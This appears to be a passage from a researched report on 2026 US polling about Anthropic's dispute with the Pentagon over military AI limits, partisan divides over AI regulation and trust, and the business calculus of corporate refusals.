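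On the penalty itself, ITIF's release stated that 50% of Americans saw overreach. That figure is for people who had heard of the dispute. Among all adults it was 47%. The error is small, but the two numbers together indicate how the rest answered. If "aware" means the 44% who had heard more than "not much", then the share calling the penalty overreach among everyone else was about

$$\frac{47 - 0.44 \times 50}{0.56} \approx 45\%$$

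By the same calculation, about 24% of them called it necessary. So more than two-thirds of people who knew little or nothing about the dispute gave an opinion on it, and they must have relied largely on the description in the question.

Robbins found almost the reverse, with 48% approving of the supply-chain label and 24% disapproving. Many respondents may have understood "supply-chain risk" as a warning about a product. In the same survey, 38% thought that restricting the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI would improve military readiness and 14% thought it would weaken readiness, although it is unclear from the item who would impose the restrictions. Respondents also wanted companies to have a major or limited say in military use, by 61% to 24%, and 56% worried at least somewhat that the case could discourage companies from speaking up about dangerous uses. Robbins did not publish the full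 questions, so it is hard to know how much of the approval was for punishing the company.

The answer options affect poll results as much as the descriptions do. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do about a company that refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Of the respondents, 41% chose to negotiate, 12% to require the company to allow those uses, and 16% to ban it from doing business in the United States. Respecting the refusal was not an option. When Change Research offered that option, 42% chose it and 23% preferred a compromise.

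None of the published questions included the option of the Pentagon ending the contract and buying from another company, an outcome that Anthropic, Judge Lin and Thayer, who supports the Pentagon, all accept. Respondents who favor that outcome might pick "the company should decide", because the company keeps its limits, or "the military should decide", because the military gets what it wants elsewhere. The published results therefore don't show how many people favor it.

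Spoken answers are not limited to fixed options, but what the interviewer says first can still influence them. Between 23 March and 3 April, Slingshot Strategies told 1,087 adults that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had "blacklisted" it and signed with OpenAI. It then asked what they thought of AI in war. People from both parties praised Anthropic, but Slingshot had not told them the Pentagon's reasons and did not report how many praised the company. Most respondents had little to say about any particular AI company. On another question, a plurality supported the military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. Praising Anthropic's refusal evidently did not commit people to opposing military AI. Anthropic's two limits also do not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve.

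### Republicans and the named dispute

Republican support for the company's side falls as the questions move from a general duty to a named dispute. The partisan gap is the Republican share minus the Democratic share.

| Question | Republicans on the company's side | Democrats on the company's side | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February: responsibility to set limits | 65% | 73% | −8 |
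| Morning Consult, 25 February: right to restrict uses | 43% | 58% | −15 |
| Morning Consult, 25 February: penalty is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 39% | 57% | −18 |
| Data for Progress, 6–8 March: no compulsion for personal data | 52% | 74% | −22 |
| Data for Progress, 6–8 March: no compulsion for military operations | 36% | 67% | −31 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March: companies may restrict military use | 24% | 64% | −40 |
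| Change Research, 8–12 March: Anthropic over Hegseth | 14% | 78% | −64 |

Mentioning national security lowered support for the company's position from 65% to 43%, and party cues probably had little to do with the drop. The same people answered both questions on the same day, neither question named a politician, and support fell among Democrats too.

After that, Republican support fell from 43% to 24% to 14%, while Democratic support rose from 58% to 64% to 78%. A party cue would produce this split, whereas a question that was simply harder on the company would have lowered support in both parties.

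These shifts nearly cancel out in the national figures, so naming Hegseth appears to make little difference there. Among people who took a side, 65% backed the company in Morning Consult's question on the right to restrict, 64% in the Economist/YouGov poll and 60% in Change Research's. But between the Economist/YouGov and Change Research polls, the company's share fell from 34% to 18% among Republicans who took a side and rose from 86% to 95% among Democrats who did.

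This is not proof, for several reasons. The Economist/YouGov question named neither Anthropic nor Hegseth, yet only 24% of Republicans backed the companies, so 19 points of the 29-point drop from 43% to 14% came before a pollster named Hegseth in the question. The news may have supplied the cue, since Trump had attacked Anthropic on 27 February, between the two polls. But the wording also changed. Morning Consult mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which many Republicans dislike, while YouGov mentioned no particular use. The United States was also at war by the time of the March polls, which may have made Republicans less willing to let a company restrict the military.

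Hegseth's popularity doesn't show either whether people answering Change Research's question were rating him. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 29% of Americans had a favourable opinion of him, 43% had an unfavourable one and 28% didn't know. Those figures are close to the 31%, 47% and 21% in Change Research's question, but they are about as close to the 25%, 44% and 32% in YouGov's own question that left him out.

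The samples differ too. Change Research surveyed registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other adults and so are more likely to know which side their party is on. Its question also described Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence without conditions, and some Republicans may have chosen that principle regardless of who stated it.

EMI's poll, by contrast, found similar support for company limits in both parties and almost equal opposition, at 20% among Republicans and 21% among Democrats. EMI asked about limits without giving the government's side, so its result resembles the small gap on Morning Consult's question about responsibility. Its breakdown by panel also gives a rare measure of how much the source of respondents matters. In one panel, 52% supported limits and 14% opposed them, while in another, 36% supported them and 31% opposed them. This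 16-point gap in support on the same question is larger than the 10-point difference among Republicans between the Economist/YouGov and Change Research polls.

The difference between men and women also reverses from poll to poll. In EMI's poll, 54% of men and 42% of women supported the limits, while in Change Research's, 36% of men and 48% of women said the company should decide. Data for Progress found a similar pattern to Change Research, with 44% of men and 33% of women willing to let the government compel access for military use. EMI's even split between the parties is therefore weak evidence on its own.

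### An experiment that would settle it

A pollster could test how much the names affect people's answers by randomly splitting respondents into two halves. One half would read about "an AI company" and "the military", and the other about Anthropic and Hegseth, with the same uses, arguments and answer options.

This would not be expensive. Suppose the names lower Republican support from $p_1 = 0.24$ to $p_2 = 0.14$, the difference between the two March polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 95% standard, the pollster needs the following number of Republicans in each half:

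$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 237$$

The Economist/YouGov poll had 1,563 respondents, 31% of them Republicans. At that share, a poll would need about 1,530 people to include two groups of 237 Republicans. Weighting would raise that number somewhat, but any of several pollsters could have run this test at little extra cost by splitting their sample.

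A third version could say that a Democratic defence secretary had made the same demand of an unnamed company. If Republicans then moved towards the company and Democrats away from it, the cause would be partisanship. If Republicans still backed the secretary, the cause would be respect for military authority. Prior knowledge of the dispute could hide the effect, so the pollster should begin by asking whether people have heard of it, listing it among other news items, and analyse those who haven't separately.

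### The case against a company veto

Critics of a company veto mostly accept that military AI needs limits, but object to a company setting them. Voters can remove a president and Congress can end a programme, but the public has no similar control over the head of an AI company. The Washington Examiner opinion article *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argues that corporate terms of service should not override lawful military missions. It also repeats the Pentagon's point that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal.

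Anthropic replied that the law lags behind AI, which answers that point but not the one about elections. A right to refuse belongs to every supplier, including one whose limits Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as a firm that forbade using its software to defend an ally.

Supporters of the company can say that a supplier who refuses withholds only its own product. The Pentagon was able to move most of its classified AI work to other models. The argument depends on competition. If the few companies able to build the best models all adopted the same restrictions, their contracts would in effect set national policy, and the objection about elections would be much stronger.

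Voters who side with the government often mention money. One told Change Research that Anthropic "accepted $200 million of US funding" and could not then decide how the technology is used. Another compared the company to a fork maker that forbids customers to eat with their right hand. The first voter is partly wrong, because the $200 million was the maximum value of a contract for services. The second voter's objection is fairer, since buyers expect to use what they have paid for as they like. But companies usually license software on conditions, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's before it asked to remove them.

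A third argument is that limits on military AI belong in law. Daniel Castro, a vice president of ITIF, said that "ad hoc standoffs" between the Pentagon and individual firms can't settle such decisions, and that the country should debate what it expects of AI companies and write it into statute. ITIF's own poll gave Anthropic's supporters some of their best figures. Anthropic could agree with much of Castro's argument, since it has complained that the law is out of date. The disagreement is over whether the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause or a company's contract should set the limit until Congress acts.

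Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 57% supported legal limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools in order to protect privacy and constitutional rights, and 26% opposed them. Most polls on regulation, however, are about rules for companies. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 9–10 March and found that 43% saw more risk in letting companies develop AI with little regulation, while 33% saw more in strict rules that might let China lead. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see light regulation of companies as the bigger risk (48% to 42%).

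In a May survey of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 85% supported independent audits of advanced AI companies. The sponsor wants such rules, and another of its questions offered two forms of government safety approval and "neither", with no argument for leaving companies alone. Still, these results make it unlikely that Republicans who oppose Anthropic's refusal do so because they generally prefer unregulated AI. They may well want the government to restrain companies but not want companies to restrain the government.

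### Whom people trust to decide

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. YouGov carried out the largest survey on the question for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025, before the dispute became public. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15% of the 51,993 people surveyed, all aged 16 and over, trusted AI companies to make these decisions, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. The survey also found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

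Anthropic campaigns for regulation, so the 71% figure serves its interests, but other sources also show low trust. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, and 25% were unsure.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from its probability panel on 17–23 February, just before the dispute came to a head. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in August 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively was 67%, up from 62%. People who say the government should set the rules often doubt that it will set them well.

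People trust the military more than they trust the government's ability to regulate. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), conducted from 18 February to 1 March, 58% trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, and 47% trusted technology companies. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, only 26% had at least a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it. The Pentagon's argument should therefore be more persuasive on weapons than on surveillance. Data for Progress found such a difference, with 39% of respondents willing to let the government compel access for military operations and 29% for analysing citizens' data.

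In one survey, 53% of Americans want companies to be able to restrict military uses of AI, but in another, only 15% trust companies to make decisions about AI. If the two surveys describe the same public, at least 38% of Americans would give companies a right they don't trust them to use well. This is probably because a veto requires less trust than control does, since a company that refuses can prevent a use but can't order one. Someone who distrusts both the Pentagon and Anthropic may reasonably prefer that a dangerous use go ahead only if both agree to it.

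In the Economist/YouGov poll, people who expected AI to have mostly bad effects on society backed the companies' right to restrict military uses by 52% to 18%, while those who expected mostly good effects leaned slightly towards the military, by 45% to 40% (YouGov, 2026). This suggests that support for the companies does not come from admiration for them, because if it did, people optimistic about AI would be more likely to back them.

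### Seven countries on who should make the rules

The best evidence from outside the United States is an experiment on AI regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating it. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms set the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

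In this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary the features independently, so they can compare how often people chose proposals with government rules and proposals with company rules, whatever the other features were. People chose proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation. They chose proposals with government rules only 3 points more often than those with company rules, or about 51.5% versus 48.5% of the time.

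Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should regulate AI. People preferred government authority in warfare and policing but had no clear preference in the workplace. Americans were among those who favoured government authority, and left-right ideology made no difference to the results. The findings modestly support Castro's view that the public wants limits to come from public institutions. They support the Pentagon less, because the government was the customer in the Anthropic dispute and its own use of AI was in question. A person can want the state to regulate AI firms and still approve when a firm refuses to help the state monitor its citizens.

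Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. That is plausible for Brazil, but it is a guess made after seeing the results, and seven countries are too few to test it.

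People preferred international to national rules more strongly for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. Across all three areas, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so the publics of the two leading AI powers are the least interested in sharing authority over AI.

There seem to be no comparable surveys in other countries on whether a company may refuse military uses. The American questions would be hard to reuse abroad. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects Americans, so a German or Brazilian has less reason to value it, and many foreigners would be judging a dispute between an American company and a military that is not their own. A useful question would have to specify the nationality of the company, the military and the citizens involved.

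## How opinions about AI are dividing by party

In February 2026, Republicans and Democrats were 8 points apart on whether technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products. Two weeks later, when Change Research asked voters to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, the gap was 64 points. The dispute may have opened a lasting partisan divide over AI, or people may have been reacting to the names. Polls on AI in general, some dating back to 2021, help distinguish between these explanations.

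### How an issue becomes partisan

Few issues start out partisan. In 1970, Congress passed the Clean Air Act almost unanimously and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it, but environmental rules now divide the parties sharply.

Political scientists usually describe opinion dividing by party as a sequence. Politicians take opposing positions because of ideology, donors or the chance to win votes. Their supporters learn which position is their party's, often from a party cue alone. People without a firm view then adopt the party's position, and some who had a firm view change it. Opinion can also divide by party when voters who care about an issue switch parties and keep their opinion.

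The sequence stops if voters don't notice the politicians' positions, or if a party's leaders contradict each other. When it continues to the end, arguments matter less. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus showed this in a 2013 experiment. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the design. Respondents read strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. Some saw no party endorsements, some read that the parties leaned different ways, and others read that the parties were far apart. People who believed the parties were far apart tended to follow their own party even when its arguments were weak, and they were more confident in their opinions.

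*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local officials were already less supportive than Democratic ones of regulating AI, including through specific rules such as bias audits for hiring software. That matches the parties' usual views on regulating business.

National leaders have sent voters a less balanced signal, with a strong cue from the president and no clear opposing one. Trump has opposed slowing down AI because China might gain, and has said that AI companies should "self-regulate". *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), an Axios article, described Democrats as "all over the map" and other Republicans as more nuanced than Trump.

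### Four attitudes in one headline

Reports of a partisan divide on AI may refer to worry about the technology, support for regulating it, trust in the companies that make it, or trust in one party to handle it. A group can rank high on one of these measures and lower on another. Young adults are now among the most worried about AI, but in a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 69% of those under 30 called federal regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

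Three sources allow comparisons by party. Pew's figures on worry come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and its figures on trust come from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), *Americans and AI 2026*. Figures on regulation and the parties come from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. All three used probability samples. In the table, a minus sign means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

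| Attitude | Answer measured | Earlier gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | More concerned than excited | +13 (2023) | −1 (June 2025) |
| Support for regulation | Government has done too little | −24 (February–March 2026) | −22 (June–July 2026) |
| Distrust of AI companies | Little or no confidence that they will act responsibly | +1 (2024) | −12 (February 2026) |
| Party trust | Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | – | −65 (February–March 2026) |

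### Worry about AI

When Pew first asked in 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, 31% of Democrats and 37% of Americans overall said it did. If the parties were about equal in size, roughly 43% of Republicans were more concerned. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, concern had risen by about 15 points in both parties, to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans.

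By June 2025, worry had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen by 5 among Democrats, leaving them nearly level at 50% and 51%. This 14-point change in the gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error with samples of about 5,000 is around 4 points before weighting. Trump returned to office between the two surveys, but surveys two years apart can't show when the shift happened.

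Pew repeated the question in June 2026 and found 52% of adults more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke the results down by age and found that since 2023 concern had risen from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults lean Democratic, so some of the apparent party shift may be an age shift, or vice versa.

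Other polls from 2026 found much wider party gaps. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Later that month, the AP-NORC Center found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

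Much of the difference between Pew's level result and the gaps of 21 to 24 points on other questions probably comes from wording. Pew's question weighs concern against excitement, so someone who feels a great deal of both counts as neutral, while "very concerned" and "very serious" measure strength of feeling. When Annenberg asked in spring 2026 whether AI's effect on the country over ten years would be good or bad, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected it to be bad, a gap of 7 points. The parties differ less over whether AI will do harm than over how serious the harm will be.

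There is also little sign that the gap in intensity is growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that between the center's spring and summer surveys, the share expecting AI's effect on the country to be "very negative" went from 24% to 22% among Democrats and from 18% to 19% among Republicans. The gap shrank from 6 points to 3, which could easily be chance. Overall opinion on the pace of AI barely moved during 2026. Pew found 63% saying "too quickly" in February and AP-NORC found 64% in September, although leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown that month.

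Republican opinion also seems unsettled. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that Republicans viewed AI favourably by 55% to 38% in December 2025, split 47% to 48% in September 2026, and returned to 54% to 39% in October. Navigator is a progressive project that advises on political messages. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, chance alone could move the gap between favourable and unfavourable views by about 13 points, so the 16-point rebound may be partly noise. Still, a swing that large would be unlikely if Republicans' views were fixed.

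### Support for regulation

In Annenberg's spring survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the centre, concluded that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", and majorities in both parties do agree. But the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is large, and headlines about "bipartisan support" often omit gaps of this size.

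By the summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying so. That 22-point gap was 2 points narrower than four months earlier, a change well within the margin of error of about 7 points on each gap. The national rise from 65% to 68% wasn't significant either. The results show no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation over those months.

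The gap between the parties is wider when a question is more closely tied to the current government. Saying that "the government has done too little" criticises an administration that most Republicans support. By contrast, when Balara's May poll asked what AI rules should put first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. A June poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, falls in between. According to the Star-Telegram, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans backed a formal review of AI models before wide release. Eight days earlier, Trump had signed an order asking companies to submit their models for review voluntarily.

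An older poll suggests that the parties were closer in 2025. The researchers who ran it expected a partisan divide over strict government regulation of AI but found none, and 58% of all respondents favoured such regulation (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The parties did differ somewhat on whether AI would threaten humanity's future, which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans expected. Nobody seems to have repeated the question, so comparing 2025 with 2026 shows that a gap is easier to find now but not how fast it grew.

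Competition with China divides the parties more than regulation itself does. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call competing with other countries a high priority for AI policy. In September Politico found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that the public was split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But when Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than other voters (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

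Republican support for international AI agreements can depend on whether a poll question names President Trump. When Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently, about six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate and about six in ten Republicans chose to act alone. But in the May poll of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% supported "President Trump negotiating" an agreement with China and 9% opposed it (ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066*, 2026). The questions differ in other ways too, but China is the country that many Republicans most want to beat, so Trump's name probably explains much of the higher support.

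### Trust in companies and in the government

Republicans and Democrats now differ in how much they trust AI companies. This new gap is the easiest to document because Pew asked the same question in 2024 and in February 2026. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Over the same two years, OpenAI's reputation divided by party, while Anthropic's hardly did, according to Axios (2026).

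The partisan gap in confidence in the government reversed. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Republicans went from 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence to 13 points less likely, a swing of 29 points. These answers must depend on who is president, because neither party's basic view of regulation could have changed that much in two years.

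The same pattern appeared soon after Trump took office. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%, so Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own government. Most people in both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

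Politicians in other countries also seem to change how they talk about AI when they gain or lose power. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. After controlling for ideology, country and year, it found that parties in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties put more emphasis on threats and regulation. Democrats' rising worry since 2025 might therefore come partly from being in opposition, and that part would fade if they won the presidency. This evidence is indirect because it covers what politicians said rather than public opinion, and less than 1% of parliamentary speeches dealt with AI and work.

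### Which party people trust on AI

Polls from 2026 differ on which party has the advantage on AI. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll reported by Rothschild gave Republicans a 2-point edge. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead. An April poll for Fox News had Democrats slightly ahead (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

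| Poll | Date in 2026 | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | No party chosen | Democrats' share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara for Fox News | 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published 15 September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Labow for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 29 September | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
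| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a mid-September survey of 1,074 likely voters, also reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats on AI, but only subscribers can see the party figures.

The most obvious difference between the polls is how easily people could avoid choosing a party. AP-NORC let respondents say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Fox News pressed voters to choose, and only 3% did not. Pressing people to choose makes lukewarm supporters of a party look loyal. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten of each trusted neither. In the Fox News poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own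 party.

The share of undecided people doesn't explain which party leads. Among people who chose a party, Democrats had 49% to 53% in three polls and 58% or 59% in the other two, and both groups of polls include some with many undecided people and some with fewer.

Sampling error doesn't explain it either. For shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in a poll of $n$ people, the margin of error on the lead is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

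The leads in the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls differ by 15 points. If each poll reached about 1,000 voters, the margin of error is 5 or 6 points for each lead and about 8 points for the difference between them.

In September, AI company leaders called for a slowdown and Trump attacked the people issuing warnings. This might have helped Democrats, but AP-NORC found a near-tie at the end of the month. Navigator's question compared Democrats with "Trump and Republicans", which may have lowered support for Republicans, but Quinnipiac found a larger Democratic lead with a question that named only the parties.

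Another possible cause is that many respondents in Quinnipiac's poll named the party they planned to vote for when asked about each issue. Democrats led by 12 points in the race for the House and by 13 on AI, and they led on all seven issues, from 3 points on immigration to 24 on health care. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats also led on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit, by 7 to 10 points, but trailed slightly on AI, so its respondents must have judged AI separately. The two polls differ on whether AI is an exception to the Democrats' general lead, and the published figures don't show why.

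Some polls suggest that voters' views of the parties are less settled on AI than on older issues. In Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues. In March, when Republicans were evenly split between positive and negative views of AI, Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster for NBC News, called the issue "up for grabs" (The Greek Courier, 2026).

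The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans to imagine Harris as president instead of Trump (*AI Topline*, 2026), and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest for any of eight issues. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Almost a quarter of Americans said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, the largest such share on any issue. However, few people know what Harris would have done about AI, so the answers mostly reflect what respondents think of Trump.

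Most Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but that disapproval has not turned into trust in Democrats. AP-NORC found 31% approving and 67% disapproving, while Navigator found 33% approving and 52% disapproving. The gap in disapproval probably reflects how many people each pollster allowed to be unsure.

### Republicans and state AI laws

Trump's voters are split on AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found that 42% of them thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 42% thought the opposite. Only 13% wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out.

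Politico also separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't.

| View | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| Making AI safe matters more, even if China develops it faster | 42% | 54% |
| The administration has done enough to ensure that the US leads on AI | 55% | 43% |

This is roughly what the theory of party cues predicts. The voters most attached to Trump are closest to his position, although even they split evenly, at 42% each, between making AI safe and beating China as quickly as possible.

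Republican politicians have fought over whether states may pass their own AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a ten-year moratorium on such laws to Trump's main budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned against the moratorium because it would have upended existing laws in her state, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and promoted an AI "bill of rights", but the proposal failed. The Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed a bill on AI safety and transparency. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from acting.

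The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank that favours regulating AI, argues that Republican leaders are out of step with their voters. In its survey, Trump voters in Republican-leaning states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. They also agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The institute chose the statements, so this last result is weaker evidence than the votes in Congress.

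Republican voters still tend to prefer federal AI rules to state ones. In Politico's poll, 59% of Trump voters thought the federal government should set the rules and 24% preferred the states, similar to the 51% and 27% among Harris voters. A voter can want national rules and still object to cancelling state laws before those rules exist. Blackburn took that position in 2025 and later released a federal AI bill whose full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos" (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). The argument within the party is therefore less about whether to regulate AI than about when to override state laws.

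### Is AI safety becoming a Democratic position?

The argument that AI safety, meaning the effort to keep AI from causing serious harm, is becoming a Democratic cause is based on how the parties' views are changing. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats and no longer are. Democrats are far more likely to call the risks very serious, and they have turned against AI companies while Republicans have come to view them more favorably. The president has taken a side, and Republican officials were less supportive of regulation before most voters had thought about it. If Democratic leaders settle on a common position, voters will get opposing cues from the two parties, which made arguments count for less in the 2013 experiment.

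On the other reading, Americans still broadly agree about AI but are divided over Trump and the companies he favours. The gaps between the parties fit this reading well. They are about 6 points on whether rules should protect the public, 12 on formal reviews of AI models, 24 on whether this government has done enough, and 65 on whether Harris would have done better than Trump. In September about eight in ten Americans said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The party with more confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed when the White House changed hands.

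Opposition among Republicans to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, even though the Trump administration wants to build more AI infrastructure. The 15-point rise is about twice its margin of error. Among Democrats, opposition rose from 57% to 69%. The national rise was almost the same among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so a change in the sample did not cause it. Electricity bills and nearby construction may matter more to people than what their party's leaders say. Those local concerns would matter less for questions about military AI or distant risks, which few voters can judge from their own lives.

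The second reading better describes opinion in 2026, at least on what people want the government to do. It is less convincing on competition with China, where Republicans and Democrats appear to have different priorities regardless of who is president. Trade-offs with China also come up whenever politicians debate military AI. A change of president would test both readings. If Republicans again become the more worried party under a Democrat, the current pattern mostly reflects who holds power; otherwise, the parties have taken lasting sides.

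## What AI companies gain and lose by refusing the government

Most Americans who took a side in early 2026 thought companies should be allowed to limit how the military uses their AI. That opinion matters to companies only if it changes which products customers buy, where engineers work, what investors will pay for shares, or what officials think they can do without consequences. Anthropic's refusal tested all four. By the end of the year, the company had lost most of its classified Pentagon work and completed the largest share offering on record.

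### When refusing pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. Refusing a government demand then pays if

$$G > L + pC$$

where $G$ is what the company gains from customers and staff who like the refusal, and $L$ is the value of the contract it loses. $p$ is the chance that the government punishes the company in addition to ending the contract, and $C$ is what the punishment costs.

Take invented figures of $600 million gained, $200 million lost and a $2 billion punishment. Refusing breaks even when

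$$p = \frac{600 - 200}{2{,}000} = 0.20$$

so it pays if the chance of punishment is below 20%. If the punishment would cost $8 billion, a 5% chance is enough to make refusing a bad bet. A government can therefore deter companies with a threat it will probably never carry out, as long as the threat is large. A penalty of less than $400 million, by contrast, would not deter this company even if it were certain.

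The formula leaves out conscience. Anthropic said in February that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If that is literally true, no value of $p$ or $C$ would have changed its decision. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* called such refusals strategic and argued that Anthropic's valuation depends on its brand as the "safe" alternative. When refusing is also good business, outsiders can't tell whether a company acted on principle or out of self-interest. Even if the motive was principle, the gains and losses still matter because they affect whether other companies follow.

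### Customers

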